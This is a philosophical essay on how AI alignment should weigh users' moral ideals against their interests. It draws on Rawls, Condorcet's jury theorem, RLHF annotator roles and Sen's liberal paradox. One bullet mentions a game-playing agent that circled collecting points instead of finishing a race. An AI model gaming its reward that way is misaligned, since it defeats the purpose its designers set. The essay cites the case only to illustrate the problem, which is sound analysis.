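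For perfectionists such as Raz, an ideal should guide policy if it is sound, and the number of people who hold it does not make it sound. A perfectionist's reason to discourage contraception would be that it is wrong, not that ninety people object to it, and that reason would hold even if nobody objected. Perfectionists therefore don't give weight to ideal claims merely because people make them, either. They are making what Barry called ideal-regarding arguments.

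Perfectionists also point out that people disagree about justice as deeply as they do about the good. Libertarians and socialists have argued over taxation for generations. If reasonable disagreement rules out a policy based on religion, it should presumably rule out one based on a theory of fair taxation, and then governments could hardly do anything.

In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong distinguishes disagreement about justice from disagreement about the good. Reasonable people who disagree about justice still share a commitment to fair terms of cooperation among free and equal citizens and dispute what follows from it, whereas people who disagree about the good may share no premise at all. A citizen who loses an argument over tax can see that the winners appealed to fairness, which she also accepts, even if she thinks they misjudged it. When she loses because the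 winners' scripture forbids something, they have given her no reason based on anything she accepts.

Quong's answer works for disputes about tax, but it depends heavily on his definition of "reasonable", which guarantees shared premises by excluding everyone who lacks them. It works less well for disputes about who has claims. The vegetarian and the slaughterhouse owner may both believe in fairness among citizens and still be unable to settle their dispute, because they disagree about whether pigs are owed fairness too.

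### How the view entered AI alignment

Gabriel brought these ideas into alignment research by distinguishing six possible targets. An AI system could be aligned with a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or with values.

- Literal instructions lead to the mistake of King Midas. In one boat-racing game, an artificial agent trained to maximize its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
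- A system that grasps what someone intends may still help her do harm.
- Behaviour can reveal addiction, and people who have had little may have learned to want little.
- Better information would not stop someone from wanting to hurt others.
- Serving interests can conflict with rights, as when a society would gain by punishing an innocent scapegoat.

Gabriel concluded that systems should follow principles, which can combine several of these targets and set limits on each.

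Gabriel argued that even if someone found the true moral theory, this would not settle which principles to choose, because reasonable people would remain unconvinced and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He saw the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and he considered three ways to do this: building on an existing overlapping consensus, perhaps about human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position or beliefs; and combining their views by voting or some other rule of social choice.

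One review of 84 documents on AI ethics found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but also found that people interpreted these principles very differently. Everyone can endorse fairness while disagreeing about what it requires an AI assistant to do.

Gabriel and Keeling develop the proposal in their account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that developers must justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects, and that the system should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. Their outline of the account does not divide claims into claims of interest and claims of ideal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests where such a division would come from, since it leaves the proper scope of each party's claims to principles that result from fair social deliberation. On that approach, the participants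 decide how much weight an ideal gets. But they need a rule for deciding, and if they vote, the ninety will outvote the ten unless someone has already excluded certain questions from the vote.

Schuster and Kilov reject crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI because none of them gives people an epistemic or political reason to accept a decision they think is wrong. A patient has an epistemic reason to defer to a surgeon who knows more, and a voter has a political reason to accept the result of an election she lost.

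Their epistemic argument compares moral judgment with recognizing faces. A system trained on clear photographs can identify faces in blurred ones, and people can check its answers because they know independently who is in the picture. Nobody has such a check for controversial moral questions. If most people who supply the training judgments share a prejudice against the old, the system will learn it, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

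Schuster and Kilov imagine a dispute over whether past drug abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people could debate a stated policy and know what their votes meant, whereas people who rate individual cases for a training set cannot know what policy the system will learn from their ratings. Constitutional AI improves on this because people can debate the written principles, but training then turns those principles into behaviour that nobody voted on and few could predict.

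A defender of these methods might say that voters can't foresee how officials will apply a law either. Schuster and Kilov agree that people routinely accept decisions by unelected officials, and say they do so because elected bodies oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasonable justifications that people can contest. They recommend the same two conditions for AI. Under their proposal, the company would owe the ninety an explanation and a way to appeal, even if it never counted their objections.

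### Choosing principles without knowing one's position

Rawls's best-known device for finding fair principles is the veil of ignorance. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it or their conception of the good, so nobody could tailor the principles to suit themselves.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried a version of the veil of ignorance in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were computer bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which benefited those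 who already had the best fields. Participants in the control condition knew their field before choosing, while those behind the veil learned it afterwards.

| Study | Participants | Variation | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, veil against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times |
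| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% of the control group. Participants who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely to keep that principle after the veil (29% compared with 33%). In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%.

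These results support using a veil to decide how to divide benefits. They provide little evidence about ideals, because the experimental veil hid only which field a person would get. Participants knew their own religion and politics, and neither principle conflicted with anyone's convictions. To test the contraception case, participants would have to choose a rule without knowing whether they were among the ten or the ninety, and it is hard to see how an experiment could make people forget their own faith.

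In an older experiment, 34 groups of people each had to agree unanimously on one of four principles of distribution. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts that experiment to 33 groups of AI agents. Such a study can show how the agents reason, but their agreement gives citizens no political reason to accept the result. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, propose impartial deliberation as a way to identify principles for alignment. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Rawls's later work to argue that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation. An assistant that followed this advice would tell a user who asked about the ethics of contraception that people disagree, and why, without blending their views into one mild answer.

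### Whether a company's assistant is political power

The argument so far assumes that rules for an AI assistant need the same kind of justification as laws. Rawls designed his principles for a society's basic structure, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and left associations such as churches free to follow their own doctrines. A company that refuses to discuss contraception does not use legal force against anyone, and a user who dislikes the refusal can try a competitor. If a Catholic publisher may decline to print a book about contraception, a Catholic software firm can presumably decline to answer questions about it.

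Gabriel argued in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that AI systems now help shape the basic structure of society, and that where they do, they must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. Schuster and Kilov likewise hold that AI operating at a large enough scale amounts to a form of governance. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a set of guidelines derived from Rawls, applies his first principle of justice directly to developers, who must ensure their systems do not threaten anyone's basic liberties.

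Others think the problem is who holds power. Bashir, in a commentary on Gabriel's papers, finds the focus on fair procedures reasonable but notes that Gabriel largely sets aside the question of control. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares AI firms with the East India Company, a private business that taxed and judged millions of people before the British Crown intervened. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique of Anthropic's constitution for its models, points out that a firm can drop voluntary principles when they become inconvenient. Its example is OpenAI, which announced personalized advertising in January 2026 after insisting for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI.

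The comparison with the East India Company goes too far, since the Company had an army and people can close an assistant. But power can be political without coercion. The important questions for the ten users are whether they can get the information elsewhere and whether they depend on the assistant for something they are owed as citizens. If a church offers its members an assistant that won't discuss contraception, and other assistants will, liberty of conscience protects the church. If a public health service gives every patient the same assistant, a refusal needs public reasons. A large private firm falls somewhere in between, and its case becomes more like the health service's as leaving becomes harder. If all the large firms refused the same questions, the ten users would have nowhere else to ask, even though no single firm had forced anything on them.

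## Whether an ideal is a vote or a piece of evidence

Even if the company may not act on the ninety objections to its answers about contraception, the objectors could be right. They are expressing a judgment that the assistant is doing something wrong, as well as a preference, and a judgment, unlike a desire for a cup of tea, can be mistaken. If ninety people warned a council that a footbridge was unsafe, the council would send an engineer rather than weigh their disapproval against the convenience of the ten people who cross it.

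On this view, an ideal claim gives the developer a reason to believe something, and she has to combine such claims differently from wants. As Rawls noted, the strength of a conviction doesn't show that it is true, so she ignores the two units of strength behind each objection. She also treats copied claims differently. A woman who wants a quiet street only because her sister does still counts as a second person who wants one, but if she thinks contraception is wrong only because her sister says so, the developer has learned only what one person concluded.

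### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority is when its members are judging a question rather than just stating what they want. His jury theorem covers votes between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. In a group of three or more, with an odd number of voters to avoid ties, the majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

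If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.17. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.41. So the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than a single voter. With 101 voters the gain is large, because on average between 55 and 56 of them are right, 51 are enough to win, and luck usually shifts the count by only about five votes.

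| Voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 25 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that the same mathematics also applies in reverse: when each voter is right slightly less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

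### Where moral judgments break the assumptions

In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), an exchange about Rousseau and Condorcet, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses how someone could do worse than a coin toss. Condorcet's explanation was prejudice, which biases people towards the wrong answer in a way that guessing does not. He also expected large assemblies to contain more ignorance and prejudice than small ones, so adding members, which helps a competent group, may also make the group less competent.

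Prejudice is a serious worry with moral questions because people with the same upbringing tend to make the same mistakes. Schuster and Kilov's point about training data also applies to polls: more judgments from people with the same prejudice don't remove it, and nobody can independently check the answers to controversial moral questions. So nobody can know in advance whether a voter's chance of being right is above or below one half.

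Independence is just as hard to achieve. In *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen (2013) imagines three voters who would be right 70 per cent of the time on average if each judged alone. One is a renowned authority who is right only 60 per cent of the time. If the other two vote as the authority does, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, and adding more followers never raises that figure.

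The same thing could happen among the ninety objectors. Suppose that everyone is right 55 per cent of the time, that the ten users think the assistant should answer, and that the developer starts with no opinion. If all one hundred people judged independently, each extra judgment on one side would multiply the odds in its favour by 55/45, or about 1.22. The objectors outnumber the users by eighty, so the odds that they are right would be more than nine million to one. But if the objectors belong to nine congregations, and each congregation follows its minister, there are only nine independent judgments against ten, and the evidence slightly favours answering.

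Nobody should take either figure literally, since the ten users have a stake that may bias them and the 55 per cent is invented. But no such change would occur if the objections were wants, because ninety people who want something still want it even if they do so because their ministers told them to.

People can talk to one another and still vote independently. Waldron argues that a voter loses her independence if she votes a certain way just because someone else does, but not if someone else's argument persuades her. Discussion may therefore make voters more competent while the theorem still applies, though Waldron admits that it can also harden prejudices. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, are less hopeful and see a fundamental tension between independence and competence. One way to understand the tension is that shared books and evidence make people better judges, but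 when a shared source is wrong, everyone who relied on it makes the same mistake.

### What a vote expresses

Whether the theorem applies depends on what people are doing when they vote. David Estlund, a political philosopher, argued in *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* (1986) that a theory of democracy should interpret votes as statements about the common interest. He considered and rejected six ways of reading them as preferences. He was not describing how people actually vote, and he left open whether they have a duty to vote this way.

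Estlund's reading helps with the philosopher Richard Wollheim's puzzle about a democrat in the minority. She votes for a policy because she thinks the state ought to adopt it. The other side wins, and as a democrat she now thinks the state ought to adopt that side's policy, so she seems to hold two incompatible views. But if her vote was an opinion about the common interest, she can treat the result as a correction. Rousseau, whom Estlund quotes in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, went further, writing that being outvoted proves merely "that I was in error".

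Rousseau's conclusion is too strong, even on Condorcet's assumptions. With 101 voters who are right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in about one vote out of six. A member of the minority has some reason to reconsider, but she may know something the others don't. Estlund found it disturbing that his solution might have the minority simply defer to the majority.

In the 1989 exchange, Estlund distinguishes an option, such as closing the slaughterhouses, from judgments about it, such as "closing the slaughterhouses is in the common interest" or "closing them is in my party's interest". Two people can vote the same way while answering different questions, in which case their votes don't pool any wisdom about either question.

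Waldron resists contrasting the common good too sharply with people's own interests. As he reads Rousseau, the general will aims at a good that serves every individual, so a competent voter relies on the interests she shares with everyone else, while an incompetent one relies on those that set her apart. Condorcet, reasoning similarly, would have let an unenlightened people vote directly only on security, liberty and property, because a direct personal interest in those matters can enlighten anyone. An interest in a question can therefore make someone a better judge of it. The ten users know what it is like to need information about contraception and be unable to get it, which most of the ninety may never have experienced.

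The choice between the two readings also affects what rights protect people from. Waldron (1990), in *Rights and Majorities*, asks how the conflict between rights and utility relates to the conflict between rights and democracy. If people vote for what they want, the two conflicts are much the same, since in both the combined wants of many people threaten to override one person's claim. If people vote for what they think is right, a majority that restricts someone's liberty may sincerely believe she has no right to it. Her complaint is then that the majority is mistaken about rights, not that it put its own satisfaction ahead of hers.

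### When some vote on interest and others on principle

In real electorates, some people vote for what benefits them and others for what they think is right. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described what can go wrong in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Suppose 100 people choose between A and B. A benefits 40 of them, and B benefits the other 60. In each group, 80 per cent believe that B is for the common good and 20 per cent believe that A is. If the 40 vote for what benefits them and the 60 vote for what they think is right, A wins by 52 votes to 48, even though B benefits the majority and most people believe it is for the common good.

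| | Think A is right | Think B is right | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 who benefit from A | 8 | 32 | 40 | 0 |
| The 60 who benefit from B | 12 | 48 | 12 | 48 |
| **Total** | **20** | **80** | **52** | **48** |

A wins, although it benefits only 40 people and only 20 think it right. If those 20 are all among the 60 who don't benefit from A, it wins by a wider margin, 60 to 40.

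Berndt Rasmussen replies that B lost in Wolff's example because 12 of the 60 people who would benefit from B were wrong about the common good, not because voters had mixed motives. Keith Graham had analysed the problem in a similar way in 1996. Wolff defined the common good as the majority's interest, which makes B the right answer. Suppose everyone first votes for what benefits them, so that B wins by 60 to 40, and people then switch one at a time to voting for the common good. If they make no mistakes, anyone from the 60 who switches still votes for B, and anyone from the 40 who switches moves from A to B, so B never loses votes. If all 100 had voted selfishly and the same 12 had misjudged their own interests, B would have lost by the same margin.

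The reply is correct, but Wolff had already conceded much of it. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) quotes, he said the key assumption is that people who vote on moral grounds can be mistaken. He concluded that nobody can rely on a democratic vote to reveal either the majority's interest or the common good.

That conclusion also holds when an option can be right for reasons other than benefiting most people. Suppose A is right for some other reason, such as saving a forest, and nobody makes mistakes. Everyone who votes on principle then votes for A. If B still wins, all its votes came from people who benefit from it, so B benefits a majority. Without mistakes, the winner is therefore always either right or in the majority's interest. But an official can't tell from the totals which it is, or whether people were asking for help or expressing a conviction.

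Mixed motives make votes weaker evidence even when they don't reverse the result. Suppose 101 people vote, B benefits 61 of them, and the right option is whichever benefits the majority. If everyone asks which option is right, and each has a 55 per cent chance of answering correctly, B wins about 84 per cent of the time. If everyone instead asks which option benefits them, with the same chance of answering correctly, the 40 people who benefit from A tend to vote for it. The average chance of a vote for B falls to about 51 per cent, and B wins about 58 per cent of the time. So Estlund overstates his point a little. Selfish votes are some evidence of what benefits the majority, though much weaker evidence than considered judgments would be. They are no evidence of whether a forest deserves protection for its own sake.

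### Three roles for the people who rate answers

RLHF can reproduce Wolff's election, because it pools annotators who choose the answer they find useful with annotators who choose the one they approve of. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers seldom make clear what role their annotators should play. He distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence, either about some fact or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority, making decisions that bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

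| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy | Usually a single yes or no, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Whether the answer is true or harmful, given what they know | A majority verdict may do, for Condorcet's reasons |
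| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the answer offensive | The percentage on each side, because the division is the fact in question |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to give this answer | A fair rule, with majority voting as the natural starting point |

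The roles also call for different checks. Designers who want annotators to extend the designers' own views can test them against answers the designers have written. OpenAI largely did this for *InstructGPT* in 2022. The designers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. That test would defeat the purpose of a panel with authority, which has to be free to disagree. Coyne warns that a company shifts its own responsibility onto annotators if it screens them for agreement and then tells the public that they represent the community.

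Coyne's distinction between two kinds of evidence matters a great deal for ideals. If nine out of ten people in a good sample object to the assistant's answers about contraception, the developer has excellent evidence that about nine tenths of the public objects, but it may have no evidence that the answers are wrong. To infer from the objections that the answers are wrong, the developer needs all the conditions of the jury theorem to hold.

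He recommends choosing a role for each question separately. For example, whether the assistant gives the right dose of a contraceptive pill is a question of fact, while whether a joke about contraception is offensive depends on what a community thinks. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he rules out the role of evidence, whether about facts or community views. The remaining roles are extension and authority.

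The ninety might object that Coyne assumes what they deny, since they believe there is a standard and that the company is violating it. Persistent disagreement doesn't refute them. People disagreed for centuries about the age of the earth, even though there was a correct answer. But Coyne also applies his point about authority to questions that have a correct answer, such as who won the 2020 American presidential election. He thinks the decision whether a model should give that answer or stay silent needs democratic input. Similarly, the company could believe there is a truth about the morality of contraception and still leave its policy on answering questions to the public.

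Giving annotators authority doesn't protect the ten users, however, because most members of a representative panel would be objectors. Coyne notes that annotators' discretion can be limited, that a designer may have reason to give minority groups extra weight, and that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and win some of them. Each of these would help the ten, but each needs a justification other than the panel's own decision.

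### Asking "for me" and "for everyone"

A question can be worded to bring out an interest, an ideal or a mixture of the two. The best-known demonstration is *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), in which Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys about driverless cars. In one, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants preferred to ride in cars that would protect them and their families, and they were reluctant to accept a law requiring cars that would sacrifice their passengers.

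Participants were asked both how cars should behave and which car they would choose for themselves, so their differing answers aren't necessarily hypocritical. A manufacturer who asked only "Which car do you prefer?" would get a mixture of both kinds of answer and couldn't separate them afterwards. It needs both, because even if the self-sacrificing car is the right one to build, people may refuse to buy it and keep driving more dangerous cars themselves.

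Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried a question designed to draw out judgments rather than preferences. A chatbot interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about how an AI model should respond to three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The researchers turned the interviews into short descriptions of what each person thought important in that situation, then asked participants which of two such values was wiser in the context. Values from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated them as experts. About 89 per cent of participants thought the outcome fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

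An outcome that participants find fair may still be unwise, and they may share a prejudice about who is wise. But the method improves on counting objections because it lets someone who disapproves of abortion acknowledge that another person understands the situation better. She couldn't express that by voting yes or no.

People sometimes change their answer to the same moral question, even when it is carefully worded. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average. They changed it more often when the choice was hard, such as when four considerations favoured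 one patient and four favoured the other.

Someone who treats the answers as evidence has to ask why they changed. If a participant was tired, her unusual answers are noise, and a developer can average them out. If she thought harder about the patients' children and revised her view, her later answers are better evidence than her earlier ones, and averaging would discard what she learned. Keswani and colleagues found signs of both random variation and systematic change, such as participants coming to rely on fewer considerations. But those participants may have been thinking more clearly or may have been bored, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

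### If there is no moral truth

All of this assumes that moral questions have objectively correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Many philosophers reject that assumption for ethics. If they are right, ninety people's conviction that contraception is wrong can't be evidence that it is, any more than ninety people's liking for jazz is evidence that jazz is correct.

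Berndt Rasmussen shows that the theorem requires only a standard that doesn't depend on how people vote, and an agreed definition of the common good supplies one. If the right option is by definition the one with the greatest total well-being, people can be right or wrong about it, just as they can about the average height of their group. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can accept this definition as a convention. But an ideal then counts only as evidence about other people's interests. The view of the ninety would be evidence that contraception does some harm, and the woman who wants a distant forest left standing even if nobody benefits would be mistaken by definition.

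A developer might instead use her own values as the standard. Even if she believes there are no moral facts, she may expect that she would change her mind about some things if she understood them better. The ninety may have noticed something she overlooked, so their objections are evidence about what she would conclude on reflection. That gives her a good reason to listen to them, but the ten users could fairly ask why her reflections should decide what they may read.

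She could also try to build the standard from everyone's rankings, so that it wouldn't be any one person's. Estlund warns that this faces a problem people usually associate with voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. His proof applies whether the rule counts ballots or defines the common good that the ballots are supposed to track.

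## What social choice theory shows about unequal weights

Arrow's theorem is about rules that use only people's rankings of the options. A rule that gives ideals their own weight needs more information: how much each person stands to gain or lose, and how much of that is an interest. A developer who had these numbers could give each option *x* a total score:

*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ [*I*ᵢ(*x*) + *w* × *D*ᵢ(*x*)]

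Here *I*ᵢ(*x*) is how much option *x* improves or worsens person *i*'s life compared with leaving things as they are. *D*ᵢ(*x*) is how far it realizes or violates that person's ideals, *w* is the weight on ideals, and Σᵢ sums over everyone. In the contraception example, if the assistant currently refuses, answering scores 80 − 180*w*, which is zero when *w* is 4/9.

People don't usually discount their own ideals, so we can assume that each person prefers whichever option gives her the higher *I*ᵢ + *D*ᵢ. Whenever *w* is below 1, the developer's rule weighs a person's interests and ideals differently than she does. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for collective decisions, has several results about what can go wrong in such cases.

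### One book and two readers

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) proves that no rule can meet three modest conditions without sometimes ranking the options in a circle. The rule must work whatever people prefer. It must rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers the first (the Pareto principle). And at least two people must each have the final say over some private matter.

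His example is a fuller version of the case of Mr A and Ms B. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Mr A, a prude, would most prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Ms B enjoy it. Ms B would like to read it, but she would rather Mr A had to read it.

1. Whether Ms B reads the book is her business, and she would rather read it than have nobody read it. So "Ms B reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
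2. Whether Mr A reads it is his business, and he would rather nobody read it than read it himself. So "nobody reads" ranks above "Mr A reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Mr A reads" to "Ms B reads", so the Pareto principle ranks it higher.
4. The ranking now goes round in a circle, and whatever the group chooses, some other option ranks above it.

To see what the weighted rule does, suppose Ms B would gain 2 units from reading the book and Mr A would lose 2 from reading it. Each also has an ideal, worth 4 units, about whether the other reads it, because he thinks the book would corrupt her and she thinks it would do him good.

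| Option | Mr A | Ms B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mr A reads | −2 (interest) | +4 (ideal) | −2 + 4*w* |
| Ms B reads | −4 (ideal) | +2 (interest) | 2 − 4*w* |

The weighted rule can't rank the options in a cycle, because it gives each one a single number. Instead, the weight determines which principle is violated. If the weight is below 1/2, Ms B reads the book, although both would prefer Mr A to read it. If it is above 1/2, Mr A has to read the book, although that should be his decision. At exactly 1/2, the three options tie, which satisfies neither principle.

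A low weight on ideals therefore protects private choices in this case but violates the Pareto principle. Sen thought we should give up the Pareto principle, at least as a universal rule, rather than the protection of private choices. But a low weight doesn't protect them reliably. If Mr A refused to read the book for religious reasons and not because he would dislike it, his refusal would express an ideal too. At a weight of 0, "Mr A reads" and "nobody reads" would then have the same score, so the rule would allow the group to choose the first.

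Gibbard tried to keep both principles by letting people waive their rights. Mr A could agree to read the book if Ms B agreed not to, and both would get what they prefer. Sen replied that Ms B could hardly make sure Mr A read it. He also objected that this solution always sacrifices a person's preferences about himself to his preferences about others. Chang, who defends Gibbard, answers that Mr A himself puts his preferences about others first.

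Under this solution, the choice between "nobody reads" and "Mr A reads" depends on whether a third option, "Ms B reads", is available. Chang accepts this strange consequence, though Arrow's conditions rule it out. If the book is in a language Ms B can't read, Mr A has no reason to waive his right, so nobody reads it. If she then finds a dictionary, he reads the book to stop her from reading it.

Others looked for the problem in the preferences themselves. Julian Blau called people meddlesome if they care more about someone else's private choice than about their own. Mr A and Ms B both meddle, and the circle would not arise if either stopped. Sen later proposed a solution of this kind, which the economist Kotaro Suzumura developed. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003) explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* that it relies on a "liberal individual", who wants her preferences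 to count only where they are compatible with what others want in their own private spheres. If Ms B is liberal, she withdraws her wish that Mr A read the book, and the preference for making him read it is no longer unanimous.

This resembles the veto that Sobel would give people over their own concerns. It differs from a discount because Ms B sets her own ideal aside, rather than having the developer do it for her. It doesn't make the weighted rule liberal. At full weight, Mr A's 4 units still outweigh the 2 that Ms B would gain from reading, so nobody reads.

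Relying on liberal individuals also makes everyone's freedom depend on what other people happen to want. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of Sen's paradox in the republican account of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. Republicans think a person is unfree if others could interfere with her at will, even if they never do, so the current tolerance of Ms B's neighbours would not reassure them.

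Some later theorists treat rights as permitted actions instead. Mr A and Ms B each decide whether to read the book. He does not and she does, but both would have preferred the reverse, so the conflict with the Pareto principle remains. Somebody must also decide which actions to permit, as when a smoker claims a right to smoke in a public space and a non-smoker claims a right to clean air. Gotoh and colleagues, who give this example, identify conditions under which people could assign such rights collectively, by ranking outcomes together with the procedures that produce them.

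Sen's theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to protect private choices, whatever weight they give to ideals, so it isn't a specific objection to discounting ideals. The weighted rule can also conflict with unanimity when nobody's private choices are at stake.

### When the rule rejects what everyone wants

Two users share an assistant. The company that runs it could use fewer computers, which would make the assistant slower but spare a distant forest. Each user would lose 3 units of interest and gain 4 units of ideal, so both want the change. If ideals count half as much as interests, each user's score is −3 + 2 = −1, the total is −2, and the company leaves the assistant as it is. Any weight below 3/4 gives the same result, which benefits neither user by their own standards.

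A smaller discount causes the same problem when the gains and losses are closer in size. If ideals have a weight of 0.9, the rule rejects an option that takes 9.5 units of interest from each person and gives each 10 units of ideal.

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a more general theorem, which Chang examines. They showed that if a rule takes account of anything besides each person's overall utility, it will sometimes reject an option that everybody prefers. By utility they mean the satisfaction of everything a person wants, including her moral views. The two users' case can be used to follow the proof:

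1. Take two options that each user finds equally good. One is to leave things as they are, which is worth 0 to each. The other is a plan that costs each user 4 units of interest and gains each 4 units of ideal.
2. At a weight of 1/2, the rule scores the first option at 0 and the plan at −4.
3. Now improve the plan slightly, so that each user loses only 3 units. Both of them prefer the improved plan to leaving things as they are.
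4. A slight improvement raises the score only slightly, to −2. The rule still rejects the plan.

Kaplow and Shavell concluded that anyone who accepts the Pareto principle should evaluate laws by utility alone and give no independent weight to rights or fairness.

Chang objects to step 4, which assumes continuity, meaning that a small enough change in an option makes only a small difference to its score. Chang sees no good reason to require this. A rule could leave out certain preferences when people disagree and count them in full when everyone agrees. The improved plan would then jump ahead as soon as both users preferred it.

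In Chang's version, each person has a right to whichever option is fairest, and the group moves to a different one only if everyone prefers it. If Mr A and Ms B also have to divide some money, and Ms B would enjoy seeing him poor, Chang's rule gives them equal shares and still lets Mr A read the book if they both want that. A rule that added up everything they wanted might give Ms B more of the money because of her spite.

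Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that such a rule can depend on pennies. If a reform benefits everybody, everyone's ideals count, even if one person gains only a penny. If the reform cost her a penny instead, other people's ideals would stop counting. Chang answers that the pennies determine whether she has to make a sacrifice for what others want, and that fairness matters exactly when someone has to make such a sacrifice.

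This seems to be a good answer to the theorem, but it does little to address the underlying worry. As Chang says, unanimity is so rare in a large population that a decision-maker can usually ignore the exception. Suppose a million users would each lose 3 units and gain 4 from the slower assistant, and one more user, who doesn't care about forests, would only lose 3. Her objection cancels the exception, so at a weight of 1/2 the total is about −1,000,000, and the company rejects a change that all but one of its users want. Chang notes that one could relax the unanimity requirement, but a lower threshold would let a large majority impose costs on a few people for the sake of its ideals.

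Another reply is that the slower assistant would not make the two users better off. On a narrow theory of welfare, it makes each of their lives worse by 3 units, and they accept this for the sake of the forest. So one Pareto principle concerns what everyone prefers, and another concerns how well everyone's life goes. A weight of 1 always satisfies the first, a weight of 0 always satisfies the second, and a weight in between can violate both.

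| Change for each of two users | Do both want it? | Are both lives better? | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 1/2 | Total at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 interest, +4 ideal | Yes | No | −6 | −2 | +2 |
| −1 interest, +4 ideal | Yes | No | −2 | +2 | +6 |

With a weight of 1/2, the rule rejects the first change even though both users want it, and accepts the second even though it makes both their lives worse. People who favour a reduced weight as a compromise therefore can't defend it by appealing to either principle.

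One defence of excluding ideals is that the rule never makes every life worse, but this defence is weak if people are willing to accept worse lives for the sake of their ideals. Chang points out that a planner who gave no weight to people's morals, even in their own lives, would have a reason to get environmentalists to recycle less. Recycling takes time, and the planner would ignore the satisfaction they get from doing what they think is right. Liberals normally want people to make that trade-off for themselves.

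Unanimous preferences deserve less respect when people agree only because they are making different predictions. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". For example, two users may both want the assistant to explain a small religion's teachings at length, even though each would lose 3 units from slower service. One hopes the religion will grow and expects the explanations to win converts. The other hopes it will shrink and expects them to put people off. Each expects to gain 4 units of ideal, but at most one of them can be right. If one gains 4 and the other loses 4, their ideals cancel out, leaving a total loss of 6 units from slower service, whatever weight ideals are given.

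Mongin's point matters for ideals because people often hold ideals about distant events and never find out what happened. But it supports correcting people's beliefs rather than discounting their ideals. The agreement between the two users who want to spare the forest is not spurious if they are right about what will happen to it.

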